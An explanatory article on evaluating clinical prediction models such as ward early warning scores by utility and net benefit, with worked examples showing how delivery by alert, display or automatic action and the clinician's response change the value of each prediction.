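# Designing a utility function for a clinical prediction model: how delivery and clinician response set the value of each output

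## Predictions, delivery channels and utility: the basic terms

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the chance of a health event, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned return to hospital. Hospitals run these models inside the electronic health record. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published accounts of models in use concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

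Here, an output is the risk score, or the positive or negative prediction, that a model produces for one patient at one time. A utility function assigns each output a number for how much better or worse things go because of it. That number depends on how the output reaches the staff and what they can do about it. For example, a correct warning that nobody opens changes nothing for the patient, although it still counts as correct when developers judge the model by how often it is right, as they mostly do.

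### From patient data to a prediction

eCARTv5, an early warning score for adults on hospital wards, shows the steps. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it to predict a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward within the next 24 hours. It uses 97 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and what nurses record about the patient's oxygen supply. Whenever staff enter a new observation, the software assembles the latest values, carries older ones forward where a new one is missing, and runs them all through a large set of decision trees that together yield a probability. It then converts the probability to a score between 0 and 100. In the hospitals that tested the model on live data, the median admission had 74 observations, so a patient can collect dozens of scores in one stay.

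The score is not a percentage risk. When Churpek and colleagues ran the model on past admissions, only 9.0% of scores of 93 or more were followed by deterioration within 24 hours. Someone has to set a cutoff to turn a score into a prediction. The prediction is positive, meaning that the model predicts the event, if the score is at or above the cutoff, and negative if it is below. Where to put the cutoff depends on the threshold probability, the predicted risk at which acting and not acting are equally good.

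A prediction also needs a prediction window, the period in which the event has to happen for a positive prediction to count as true. For sepsis, the window could be the next 12 hours, 8 to 12 hours from now, or any time during the admission. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, treat these as different problems. They trained the same types of model on the same hospital data with the predictions placed at different times. When each prediction was made a fixed time before sepsis began, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.906, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of cases by risk. When predictions were made at regular intervals through the stay, the best result was 0.756. The first model scores higher but is of little use on a ward, because nobody there knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

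Most of the studies in the scoping review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* used prediction windows of between 30 minutes and 72 hours. A very short window leaves staff no time to intervene, but in several of the studies performance fell as the window grew longer.

### The four outcomes

Once the window has closed, every prediction belongs to one of four groups:

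- True positive: the model predicted the event, and it happened.
- False positive: the model predicted the event, and it did not happen.
- False negative: the model did not predict the event, and it happened.
- True negative: the model did not predict the event, and it did not happen.

Take a ward model that scores 1,000 patients once each. Fifty of them deteriorate within the prediction window. The numbers are invented for illustration.

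| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction | 30 true positives | 120 false positives | 150 |
| Negative prediction | 20 false negatives | 830 true negatives | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of events that the model predicted, here 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that came true, here 30 / (30 + 120) = 20%. Moving the cutoff usually improves one measure and worsens the other. Raising it from 93 to 97 in eCARTv5 increased precision from 9.0% to 14.2% and reduced sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%.

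The invented figures are realistic in size. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores across 362,926 hospital admissions, 4.6% of which included a deterioration. At a cutoff of 94, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 52.2% and a precision of 17.3%. The Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with a widely used record system, had almost the same sensitivity at its matched cutoff but a precision of only 6.3%. Those percentages come from counting every score as a separate prediction. When results are counted by admission, eCARTv5 flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated, and about 19% of the patients it flagged later deteriorated. The table scores each patient once, so both ways of counting give the same result.

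The table also describes a model that runs silently, meaning nobody acts on its output. If staff respond to a correct warning, they may prevent the deterioration, and the patient then counts as a false positive.

Sensitivity and precision are count-based metrics, calculated from the numbers of true and false predictions, with each prediction weighted equally. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022) argue in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* that such metrics measure a model's worth incorrectly when some true predictions help more than others, or when some do harm.

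### Delivery channels

None of the 1,000 outputs has an effect until it reaches a person or triggers an order. Amusa and colleagues sort the routes hospitals use into five types.

| Delivery channel | Who sees the output | When | Is a negative prediction visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | The clinician working in the patient's record | In the middle of a task, once the score reaches the cutoff | No, nothing appears |
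| Passive display | Anyone who opens the right screen | Whenever they look | Yes, as a low score or a colour |
| Worklist | The staff who work through the list | When they next open it | Only as a name missing from the list |
| Linked order set | The clinician who can place the orders | When the prompt appears | No, the prompt does not appear |
| Message to a team | The people on the distribution list | When the message arrives, wherever they are | Usually not, unless the message covers every patient |

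An interruptive alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before carrying on. It was the most common form of alert in the deployments Amusa and colleagues reviewed. A passive display doesn't interrupt clinicians, but it works only if someone looks at it.

Worklists suit staff who plan their rounds. PARADE, a tool for hospital pharmacy teams, ranks patients by their risk of an adverse drug event and updates the ranking in real time. Some worklists cap the number of patients, which can exclude a patient whose risk is nearly the same as that of the last one listed. The scoping review *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations* describes a list that cancer clinicians could open to see up to six patients with appointments in the coming week, chosen for the highest predicted risk of dying within six months.

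An order set is a prepared bundle of tests and treatments. In one sepsis system, the prompt links to the bundle, which the clinician opens by ticking a box. This shortens the path from prediction to treatment, although Amusa and colleagues note occasional overuse where the bundle starts by default. Messages to a team divide the work among several people. One sepsis prompt lets a nurse page the resident, the pharmacist and the charge nurse to meet at the bedside.

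A single model can feed several channels. CHARTwatch, an early warning system for general internal medicine wards, runs every hour. According to *From compute to care*, it sends high-risk alerts directly to the phones of the physicians and the charge nurse. It also shows each patient's risk group in the physicians' handover tool and emails the charge nurses a list of all patients twice a day. A low-risk output never triggers a phone alert, but physicians can still see it in the handover tool.

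When negative predictions are hidden, the absence of an alert is ambiguous, as Handler and colleagues point out. A patient just under the cutoff looks the same to staff as a patient at almost no risk. In the example, alerts would show staff 150 outputs, while a display would make all 1,000 available, including 20 low scores for patients who are about to deteriorate.

### Utility and usual care

The utility of an output is a number for how much better or worse things go because of it than they would have under usual care. Usual care is what would have happened without the model, and it has a utility of zero. It includes everything the ward already does, such as nurses taking vital signs, doctors making rounds and, in some hospitals, the use of an older warning score. Detecting a deterioration therefore adds no utility if the night nurse would have caught it at the same moment.

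Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019), in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, apply the same comparison to a whole decision rule. They write its effect as a difference between two averages:

E[Y(prediction used)] − E[Y(standard of care)]

Y is the patient's outcome. In Sachs and colleagues' example, which concerns Crohn's disease, Y is 1 if the patient has major abdominal surgery within five years and 0 if not, so a negative difference between the rule and standard care favours the rule. No patient can experience both, so Sachs and colleagues regard a randomised trial comparing the two as the best evidence. Even well-known tools may lack such a trial. For example, doctors use Oncotype DX, a 21-gene score for breast cancer recurrence, to decide who needs chemotherapy, but Sachs and colleagues found that none of the randomised studies of the score had directly tested whether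 deciding by it gives better results than standard care.

When zero utility is defined as usual care, the utility of an error can depend on how the prediction is used. Handler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which newly admitted patients will deteriorate. In one hospital, the ordering system uses the prediction to assign each patient automatically to intensive care or an ordinary bed. A false negative can put a patient in an ordinary bed when a physician would have chosen intensive care, so its utility is below zero. In another hospital, the physician chooses the bed first, and the model sends a notice only if it predicts deterioration for a patient in an ordinary bed. A false negative then leaves the physician's decision unchanged. Its utility is zero because the patient misses a possible benefit but is no worse off than under usual care.

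### The utility function

Handler and colleagues write the utility of a single output as

u = f(workflow, state, outcome, prediction)

The workflow covers the delivery channel, the person who receives the output and the actions open to them. The state is the condition of the patient and the ward at that moment, for instance whether treatment has already begun. The outcome records whether the event happened, and the prediction is positive or negative. Outcome and prediction alone are enough to fill in the table of four groups, while workflow and state add information that the counts omit. The function can be simple. One that Handler and colleagues offer gives a true positive a value of 1 if staff can act on it and 0 if they cannot.

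A model's total utility is the sum over its outputs:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N

If every output in a group has the same utility, the sum for the example shortens to

U = 30 × u(TP) + 120 × u(FP) + 20 × u(FN) + 830 × u(TN)

where TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the true and false positives and negatives. Suppose that the hospital uses alerts, that a true positive is worth +1 and a false positive −0.1, and that the negatives, which nobody sees, are worth 0. The total is 30 − 12 = 18. If each false alarm costs 0.3 instead, the total is 30 − 36 = −6, and the hospital would do better without the model. Now return to the cost of 0.1, but suppose that staff had already begun treating 10 of the 30 patients and gained nothing from those alerts. The total drops to 20 − 12 = 8. Sensitivity is 60% and precision 20% in all three cases.

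Handler and colleagues record benefit and harm in separate columns, both as positive amounts, and subtracting harm from benefit gives the same total. Either way, the values of individual outputs can safely be added only if the function accounts for how one output affects another. A nurse who has dismissed nine alerts during a shift may ignore the tenth, so the state has to include the number of earlier alerts.

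The idea of scoring predictions by profit and loss came out of a dispute about tornado forecasts. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. The ward model has the same problem. It is correct for 860 patients in 1,000, while a model that never predicted deterioration would be correct for 950.

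The logician C. S. Peirce joined in later that year with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a short paper that included a formula for the average profit per prediction:

(profit × TP − loss × FP) / N

Here profit is the average gain from a true positive, loss is the average cost of a false positive and N is the number of predictions. Murphy thinks this may be the first analytical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth in money. Finley had 28 true positives and 72 false positives, so the tornado forecasts had a positive net value if profit was more than about 2.6 times loss. For the ward model, the break-even ratio is 120 / 30 = 4.

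In terms of the utility function, Peirce's scheme gives all true positives one average value (the profit), all false positives another (the loss), and negative predictions a value of zero. Workflow and state affect utility only through the two averages. These are hard to obtain in medicine, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, notes that profit and loss are unknown in most applications. Dividing the formula by the profit partly solves this, because only the ratio of loss to profit then has to be specified. The result is net benefit, which Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) trace back to Peirce in *Decision curve analysis revisited*.

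## Net benefit and what it assumes about the clinician's response

Net benefit requires a ratio of loss to profit, which can be calculated from the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a clinician would treat a patient. Many clinicians can state this threshold, but few could state the ratio directly.

### From four utilities to one threshold

Suppose a clinician is deciding whether to treat a patient whose risk of an event is p. Treating gives U(TP) if the patient is a true case and U(FP) if not. Holding back gives U(FN) or U(TN). The expected utilities are

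treat: p × U(TP) + (1 − p) × U(FP)

do not treat: p × U(FN) + (1 − p) × U(TN)

Let B be the gain from treating a true case, U(TP) − U(FN), and let C be the loss from treating a non-case, U(TN) − U(FP). Treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, pt. The odds at the threshold, pt / (1 − pt), equal C / B. A clinician who would treat at a risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, therefore values treating a true case nine times as much as avoiding treatment of a non-case. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) is based on inferring these relative values from a stated threshold.

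B depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. For a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack, B is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 serious events avoided. For anyone else, C is 0.01. The threshold is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 10%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, B would be 0.19 and the threshold 5%.

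The rule also requires predictions that match real risks. If a developer divided every prediction by ten, the AUROC would not change, but a patient at 40% risk would appear to be at 4% and go untreated. A score such as eCARTv5's must be converted to a risk before anyone can compare it with a threshold.

### The net benefit of the ward model

If treating nobody is the zero point, B and C are the profit and loss in Peirce's formula. Dividing that formula by B, and replacing C / B with the odds at the threshold, gives

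net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pt / (1 − pt)

Suppose that the ward model's cutoff corresponds to a predicted risk of 10%, and that clinicians would treat at that risk. The weight on a false positive is 1/9, and the three strategies compare as follows:

- Treat the patients with positive predictions: 0.030 − 0.120/9 = 0.0167
- Treat nobody: 0
- Treat everybody: 0.050 − 0.950/9 = −0.056

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.0167 is equivalent to finding about 17 deteriorating patients in every 1,000 with no false positives. The model's net benefit is 0.072 higher than that of treating everybody. Multiplying this difference by nine gives the equivalent of sparing about 650 patients in every 1,000 an unnecessary treatment without missing any deteriorating patients.

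Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats treating nobody exactly when its precision exceeds the threshold. It beats treating everybody exactly when the event rate among patients with negative predictions is below the threshold. The ward model meets both conditions, with a precision of 20% and an event rate of 20 / 850 = 2.4% among the negatives. eCARTv5 had a precision of 9.0% at a cutoff of 93, so with a treatment threshold of 10%, using that cutoff to decide whom to treat would be worse than treating nobody. Using a cutoff of 97, where precision was 14.2%, would be better than treating nobody. Hoessly warns that the calculation becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the harms and benefits of a specific action.

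### Decision curves

Clinicians disagree about thresholds, so analysts repeat the calculation over a range of them and plot the results as a decision curve. At each threshold they reclassify every patient, count the true and false positives and apply the weight for that threshold. They draw one line for the model, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody. The highest line at each threshold marks the best strategy for someone with that threshold.

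*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) illustrates this with 100 imaginary men who have raised levels of a prostate protein in their blood. Doctors would normally biopsy all of them, and 25 have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with high-grade cancer. Biopsying only the men who test positive would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss three high-grade cancers.

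| Threshold probability | Most biopsies acceptable to find one cancer | Net benefit of biopsying all | Net benefit of using the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The marker is better than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%. To choose a range of reasonable thresholds, Vickers and colleagues imagine a urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one cancer, and who knows colleagues who would act at a risk of 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, since the procedure causes infection in about 4% of men, and that hardly any patient would refuse one at a risk above 20%. Between 5% and 20%, a statistical model in the same example had a higher net benefit than any alternative, so a hospital could adopt it without deciding whose threshold is right.

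The main argument for decision curves is that they require only one judgement, the range of reasonable thresholds, and show how the conclusion varies within it. A full decision analysis requires values for all the benefits, harms and costs, often from data that the developers do not have. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that needed only the data set used to test the model. Vickers and colleagues accept in their guide that this involves simplifying assumptions. If the curve shows clearly that a model has no benefit, a fuller analysis may be unnecessary, while an equivocal curve may justify one. Some critics object that nobody knows the threshold. Vickers and colleagues reply that a model cannot inform a decision without one. For example, a doctor who cannot say whether a 40% risk is high cannot use a prediction of 40% to make a decision.

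Decision curves can also show a weakness that accuracy measures leave unclear. In a British comparison of two cardiovascular risk models, the well-established Framingham model had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used cutoff.

### Common misuses

More than 1,500 papers in 2022 mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts. Vickers lists frequent mistakes in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023). Some concern the graph, such as leaving random noise unsmoothed, wasting space on negative values or plotting thresholds that nobody would use, such as requiring an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. Other mistakes can reverse the conclusion, such as testing a model on the data used to build it without correcting for overfitting, or declaring success whatever the curve shows.

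Another error on the list is failing to say which decision the model informs. This matters on a ward, where a positive prediction of deterioration could lead to an extra set of vital signs, a visit from the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care. Each response has its own B and C, and so its own threshold.

Researchers also use the curve to choose the threshold, but they should set the range of thresholds first and then judge the model within it. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* defines the optimal operating threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. In the biopsy example, that rule would select 5% for the marker because false positives carry the least weight there. Net benefit normally falls as the threshold rises, so the rule tends to select low thresholds, which produce more alerts on a ward.

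### Cost curves and Brier curves

Comparing net benefit at different thresholds is unsafe for another reason, which Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain by setting decision curves beside cost curves. Computer scientists developed cost curves to plot the expected loss from a model's errors as the relative cost of those errors changes. A Brier curve is a cost curve that sets the cutoff at C / (B + C), just as a decision curve does. Its loss is

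Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − pt) × FN/N + pt × FP/N]

At a 10% threshold, the ward model's Brier loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.020 + 0.1 × 0.120) = 0.06. Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the event rate minus (Brier loss) / (2 × (1 − pt)). For the ward model, this gives 0.05 − 0.06/1.8 = 0.0167, the same figure as before. At any one threshold, the model with the lowest Brier loss therefore also has the highest net benefit.

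Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree across thresholds because they scale the utilities differently. A decision curve fixes B at 1, so C grows with the threshold. A Brier curve fixes the sum of B and C at 2, so B shrinks as C grows. Neither scaling necessarily matches the clinical facts. In prostate screening, a younger man may have a lower threshold because he has more years to gain from early detection and a lower risk of complications. B is then larger at low thresholds, not fixed as in the decision curve, but it may not change by the amounts in the Brier curve. For analyses that need to combine thresholds, Millard and colleagues advise working out the costs for the specific situation.

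Sometimes thresholds have to be combined. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) deals with models that inform several decisions, using statin prescribing as an example. A hospital faces the same problem if one model turns a patient's name amber at a risk of 5% and sends an alert at 20%. The hospital cannot simply add the two net benefits, because a true positive may be worth more in one channel than in the other.

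The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score, a common measure of a model's accuracy that covers every threshold from 0 to 1, including those no clinician would use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers had already rejected it as a measure of clinical worth in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017). Millard and colleagues do take one useful idea from cost curves, an extra line on the decision curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach if its predicted risks were accurate. If the model's actual net benefit is far below that line, developers could gain a lot by recalibrating the model, without building a new one.

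Both kinds of curve are calculated from the same four counts, so switching from one to the other adds no information about how a prediction reached the clinician.

### What has to happen after a prediction

Net benefit counts the full gain from every true positive, which is correct only if every positive prediction leads to the intervention. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a patient who agrees with their doctor on a threshold of 10% will have the biopsy if the predicted risk is 10% or more and will not have it otherwise. They concede that practice can be messier, for instance when an anxious doctor recommends a biopsy despite a low risk, and suggest studying what doctors actually do with a model.

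The assumption is reasonable for a planned conversation in a clinic but much less so for a message that arrives on a busy ward. If staff act on only half of the ward model's true positives and half of its false positives, its net benefit halves to 0.0083. If they act on all of them but had already begun treating 10 of the true cases, as in the earlier example, the net benefit is 0.020 − 0.0133 = 0.0067. The formula also requires enough staff to treat everyone with a positive prediction. Singh, Shah and Vickers relax this condition in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*.

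The net benefit formula assigns zero value to negative predictions. That suits an alert system, but not a display on which a low score persuades a physician to skip a check that the patient would have had under usual care, because the formula omits the harm from false reassurance.

The comparison strategies, treating everybody and treating nobody, are realistic options for a biopsy, and Vickers and colleagues defend them on that ground in their guide. On a ward, neither describes usual care, so a model can have a higher net benefit than both and still add nothing to what the staff do unaided. An analyst who knows whom the staff would have treated without the model can plot those decisions as another strategy.

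The formula also counts each patient once, but an early warning system may score the same patient dozens of times. Ten correct alerts for one deterioration would count as ten true positives unless the analyst has a rule for repeated alerts.

Finally, the formula does not subtract anything for the alert itself. A true positive has a weight of 1 whether it appears quietly on a screen or interrupts a nurse preparing a drug. The weight on a false positive covers the harm of unnecessary treatment, since that is what clinicians consider when they name a treatment threshold.

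### Treating and interrupting have different thresholds

The risk at which a clinician wants to be interrupted is higher than the risk at which they would treat. At exactly the treatment threshold, treating and not treating are equally good by definition, so an alert takes time and gains nothing. Just above the threshold, the gain is still small. With a treatment threshold of 10%, treating a patient whose risk is 12% has an expected value of 0.12 − 0.88/9 = 0.022 true positives. If the ward would accept up to 20 interruptions for one successful early treatment, each one cancels 0.05 true positives, so the alert does more harm than good even though treating the patient is right.

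The threshold for an interruption must therefore be higher than the threshold for the treatment it prompts, by an amount that depends on how much harm the interruption does and how often staff respond. The value of an alert also depends on what the clinician already knows. A patient at 60% risk clearly needs treatment, but alerting a doctor who is already at the bedside is pointless.

The action that the alert requests can move the threshold the other way. Rechecking a blood pressure is cheap and nearly harmless, so it is justified at a lower predicted risk than a transfer to intensive care. Medicine has long used separate thresholds for separate actions. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived one threshold between doing nothing and ordering a test, and another between testing and treating at once. They calculated both from the reliability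 and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The threshold for an alert must also account for the demand on the clinician's attention.

### Test harm

Decision curve analysis can account for the burden of using a model by subtracting a term called test harm from net benefit. Analysts decide the maximum number of patients they would test to find one true case if the test were perfect, and the test harm is the reciprocal of that number. For a prostate model that requires a magnetic resonance scan, Vickers and colleagues suggest a limit of about 30 scans per cancer, which gives a test harm of 1/30, or about 0.033, at every threshold.

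Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, point out that this requires a further subjective judgement, which may depend on local resources. They doubt that every study of a new model can do this.

A constant deduction suits a scan, because every patient has one whatever the cutoff. The ward model uses data already in the record, so running it adds almost no burden per patient. The burden comes from its alerts, and their number depends on the cutoff. At the 10% threshold, the model produces 150 alerts per 1,000 patients. Deducting 0.05 true positives for each alert gives a total deduction of 7.5 per 1,000 patients, or 0.0075 per patient. This reduces the net benefit from 0.0167 to 0.0092.

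Suppose that clinicians would treat at 5%, and that lowering the cutoff to match produces 300 alerts, 36 of them true. Net benefit before any deduction is 0.036 − 0.264/19 = 0.0221. If the analyst keeps the test harm at 0.0075, the result is 0.0146. But the number of alerts has doubled, so the deduction should be 0.015, which leaves 0.0071. Keeping the test harm fixed makes the lower cutoff look about twice as good as it is, and the error would be larger if alert fatigue made staff less likely to respond. If the hospital put the same predictions on a passive display, the harm from interruptions would be zero at both cutoffs.

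## How a display and an alert give the same output different values

Moving a prediction from an alert to a passive display removes the interruption, but it also changes who sees the prediction, how soon, and how likely they are to act on it. The software can also act on the prediction automatically, by placing an order or assigning a bed. The numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives are the same under all three options, but the value of each outcome depends on which one is used.

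### Two ways of assigning beds

Handler and colleagues imagine two hospitals that differ in more than the harm from a false negative. In one, the ordering system assigns beds by the prediction alone. In the other, the physician chooses the bed first and gets a notice only when the model expects a patient in a regular bed to deteriorate.

Handler and colleagues give no figures for this example, but we can use the ward model's counts to show how much the results differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that physicians working alone would choose intensive care for 85 of the 1,000 patients, divided among the four groups as follows.

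| Group | Patients | Physician alone would choose intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 18 |
| False positives | 120 | 30 |
| False negatives | 20 | 7 |
| True negatives | 830 | 30 |

With notification, the system sends 102 notices, because 48 of the 150 positive predictions concern patients who are already in intensive care. If the physicians follow every notice, the results are:

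| | Physician alone | Automatic assignment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients in intensive care | 25 | 30 | 37 |
| Other patients in intensive care | 60 | 120 | 150 |
| Deteriorating patients who lose an intensive care bed | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Sensitivity is 60% and precision 20% in both hospitals. In both, 12 deteriorating patients gain a bed that the physician would not have given them, but automatic assignment also takes a bed from seven other deteriorating patients. The remaining 18 true positives do not change who gets a bed in either hospital. The true negatives affect beds only under automatic assignment, which frees 30 that physicians would have given to patients who did not need them.

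Notification fills 187 intensive care beds, compared with 150 under automatic assignment, and few hospitals could spare the extra beds. Its advantage is that it cannot do much worse than usual care, provided physicians choose the first bed as carefully as before. A physician who ignores all 102 notices loses some time, but every patient stays in the bed they would have had anyway. If physicians start relying on notices to correct poor choices, a false negative can do harm in this hospital too.

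### True positives

A true positive has value only if staff can still change what happens to the patient. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, point out that a model can help prevent at most as many events as it has true positives. They imagine two models that each have 100 true positives and 100 false negatives. One flags patients who would respond to treatment, and the other flags patients too ill to benefit. The models have the same sensitivity, but the first is far more useful.

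If the intervention works equally well for everyone, the number of events prevented is

(1 − ρ) × TP

where ρ is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it. With a ρ of 0.5, the ward model's 30 true positives would lead to 15 prevented events. The formula assumes that every positive prediction triggers the intervention, which suits an automatic action. With an alert or a display, someone has to respond first, so the evaluator should also multiply by the response probability. If that is 0.5 for the alert and 0.2 for the display, the 15 prevented events become 7.5 and 3.

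Clinicians can respond much more often to an alert than to a display. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians chose to assess a patient in 42% of encounters with a pop-up and 4% with an icon. Displays also differ from one another, so a response probability measured for one may not apply to another. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* contrasts a coloured message at the side of the anaesthetist's screen, which is easy to see without stopping work, with messages that users have to scroll to find.

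To be useful, a true positive must also give staff new information. Winter, Kubis and Bonafide (2019), in *Beyond Reporting Early Warning Score Sensitivity*, tested this with a year of records from a children's hospital that was considering an early warning score but had not yet switched it on. They found 39 critical deteriorations that the score would have flagged in the preceding 24 hours. In 35 of the 39, a clinician had already written a note about the patient's decline or ordered more tests or treatment before the first alert would have appeared.

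The figure of 35 may be too high or too low. Winter and colleagues counted new laboratory tests and scans as signs of recognition, although staff may order these for other reasons. But the records would not show a nurse's spoken warning to a doctor. The hospital had highly skilled staff and a well-established rapid response system, so the same alerts might be more useful at other hospitals.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the Epic sepsis model's accuracy in adults depended on predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. The study used data from 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan, and the model calculates a new score every 20 minutes.

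| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Before any of these orders, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. A clinician may order a blood culture on suspicion alone, so some predictions made after the order could still have been useful. Even so, most of the true positives in the top row came too late to prompt the first step.

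The value of a late true positive depends on how it is delivered. On a display, it is worth about zero. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes a pilot of coloured icons in which clinicians had typically acted several hours before the icon appeared. The same prediction has a negative value as an alert because it interrupts someone who is already treating the patient. An automatic order could repeat tests that the laboratory is already running.

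### False positives

A false alert always interrupts someone, and if that person responds, the patient may also have an unnecessary work-up (an examination and tests). A false positive on a display does no harm if nobody reads it. If someone reads it and acts, the work-up is as harmful as one that follows an alert. An automatic order leads to a work-up for every false positive unless someone cancels it, because no clinician gets to see the patient first and decide that the prediction is wrong.

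Clinicians spend little time on a single alert. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a count from a large American health system, where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. An evaluator who assigns a larger penalty to an interruption must therefore justify it by the effect on the clinician's attention or on the interrupted task.

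This effect depends on when the message appears. The anaesthesia team at the University of California, San Francisco, chose a message that did not interrupt because a pop-up might appear during an emergency. The message was meant to reduce the use of anaesthetic gases that warm the climate, a goal that can wait. The team might have decided differently for a message about a patient's blood pressure.

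### True negatives

In most alert systems, a true negative produces no message and has a value of zero. On a display, it appears as a low score, which may lead a physician to cancel a test or let a patient sleep through the night without a blood pressure check. Its value is then what the patient and staff save compared with usual care. If the physician had not planned a test or check, the low score also has a value of zero.

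A hospital can also send a message when the risk is low. For instance, the system could tell the physician that a patient is likely to be stable overnight and offer to cancel the night's checks. True negatives then provide the benefit, but they also interrupt the physician, as positive predictions normally do, and this lowers their value.

True negatives usually far outnumber the other outcomes, so even a small average value per true negative can affect the total utility. If the ward model's display spared one in a hundred true-negative patients an unnecessary work-up, about eight patients would benefit.

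### False negatives

In an alert system, a patient with a false negative still gets usual care. On a display, the same patient has a low score, which may falsely reassure a physician and lead them to postpone a visit. When software acts automatically, the harm depends on what it does after a negative prediction. If it only adds orders, the patient still gets usual care, but if it also cancels orders, the patient can lose some of that care, as can happen with automatic bed assignment.

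An alert differs less from a display if staff come to treat the absence of an alert as reassuring. Handler and colleagues note that users may assume a rare event will not happen unless the system notifies them. An evaluator who assigns a value of zero to every false negative in an alert system assumes that staff stay as watchful as they were before the system was introduced.

### The ward model as an alert and as a display

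Three illustrative values are enough to compare the channels for the 1,000 patients. Acting on a true case has a value of 1, averaged over patients whom early treatment helps and those it does not. An unnecessary work-up has a value of −0.1, and an interruption has a value of −0.05.

Suppose that staff respond to half of the alerts, whether true or false. The total utility is

30 × 0.5 × 1 − 150 × 0.05 − 120 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 15 − 7.5 − 6 = 1.5

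On a display, suppose that staff respond to a fifth of the positive predictions. There are no interruptions, but one false negative in ten leads to false reassurance with a harm of 1. The total is

30 × 0.2 × 1 − 120 × 0.2 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 6 − 2.4 − 2 = 1.6

The alert and the display have almost the same total value for different reasons. The alert prompts staff to help 15 deteriorating patients, but the interruptions and work-ups it causes offset nearly all of that benefit. The display prompts staff to help only six, but its drawbacks offset much less value.

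If r is the response probability, the totals simplify to

alert: 18r − 7.5

display: 18r − 2

The alert breaks even when the probability of a clinician response is about 0.42, and the display breaks even at about 0.11. At 0.3, the alert has a value of −2.1, and the hospital would be better off switching it off. The alert is better than the display only if it raises the response probability by at least 5.5 / 18, or about 0.31. In the example, the alert raises the probability by only 0.30.

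The 38-percentage-point gap that Walsh and colleagues observed would be large enough to favor the alert. If staff on this ward responded to 42% of alerts and 4% of display messages, the alert would score 0.06 and the display −1.28. The alert would be clearly better than the display but hardly better than having no model, so the evaluator should compare each channel with usual care as well as with the other channel.

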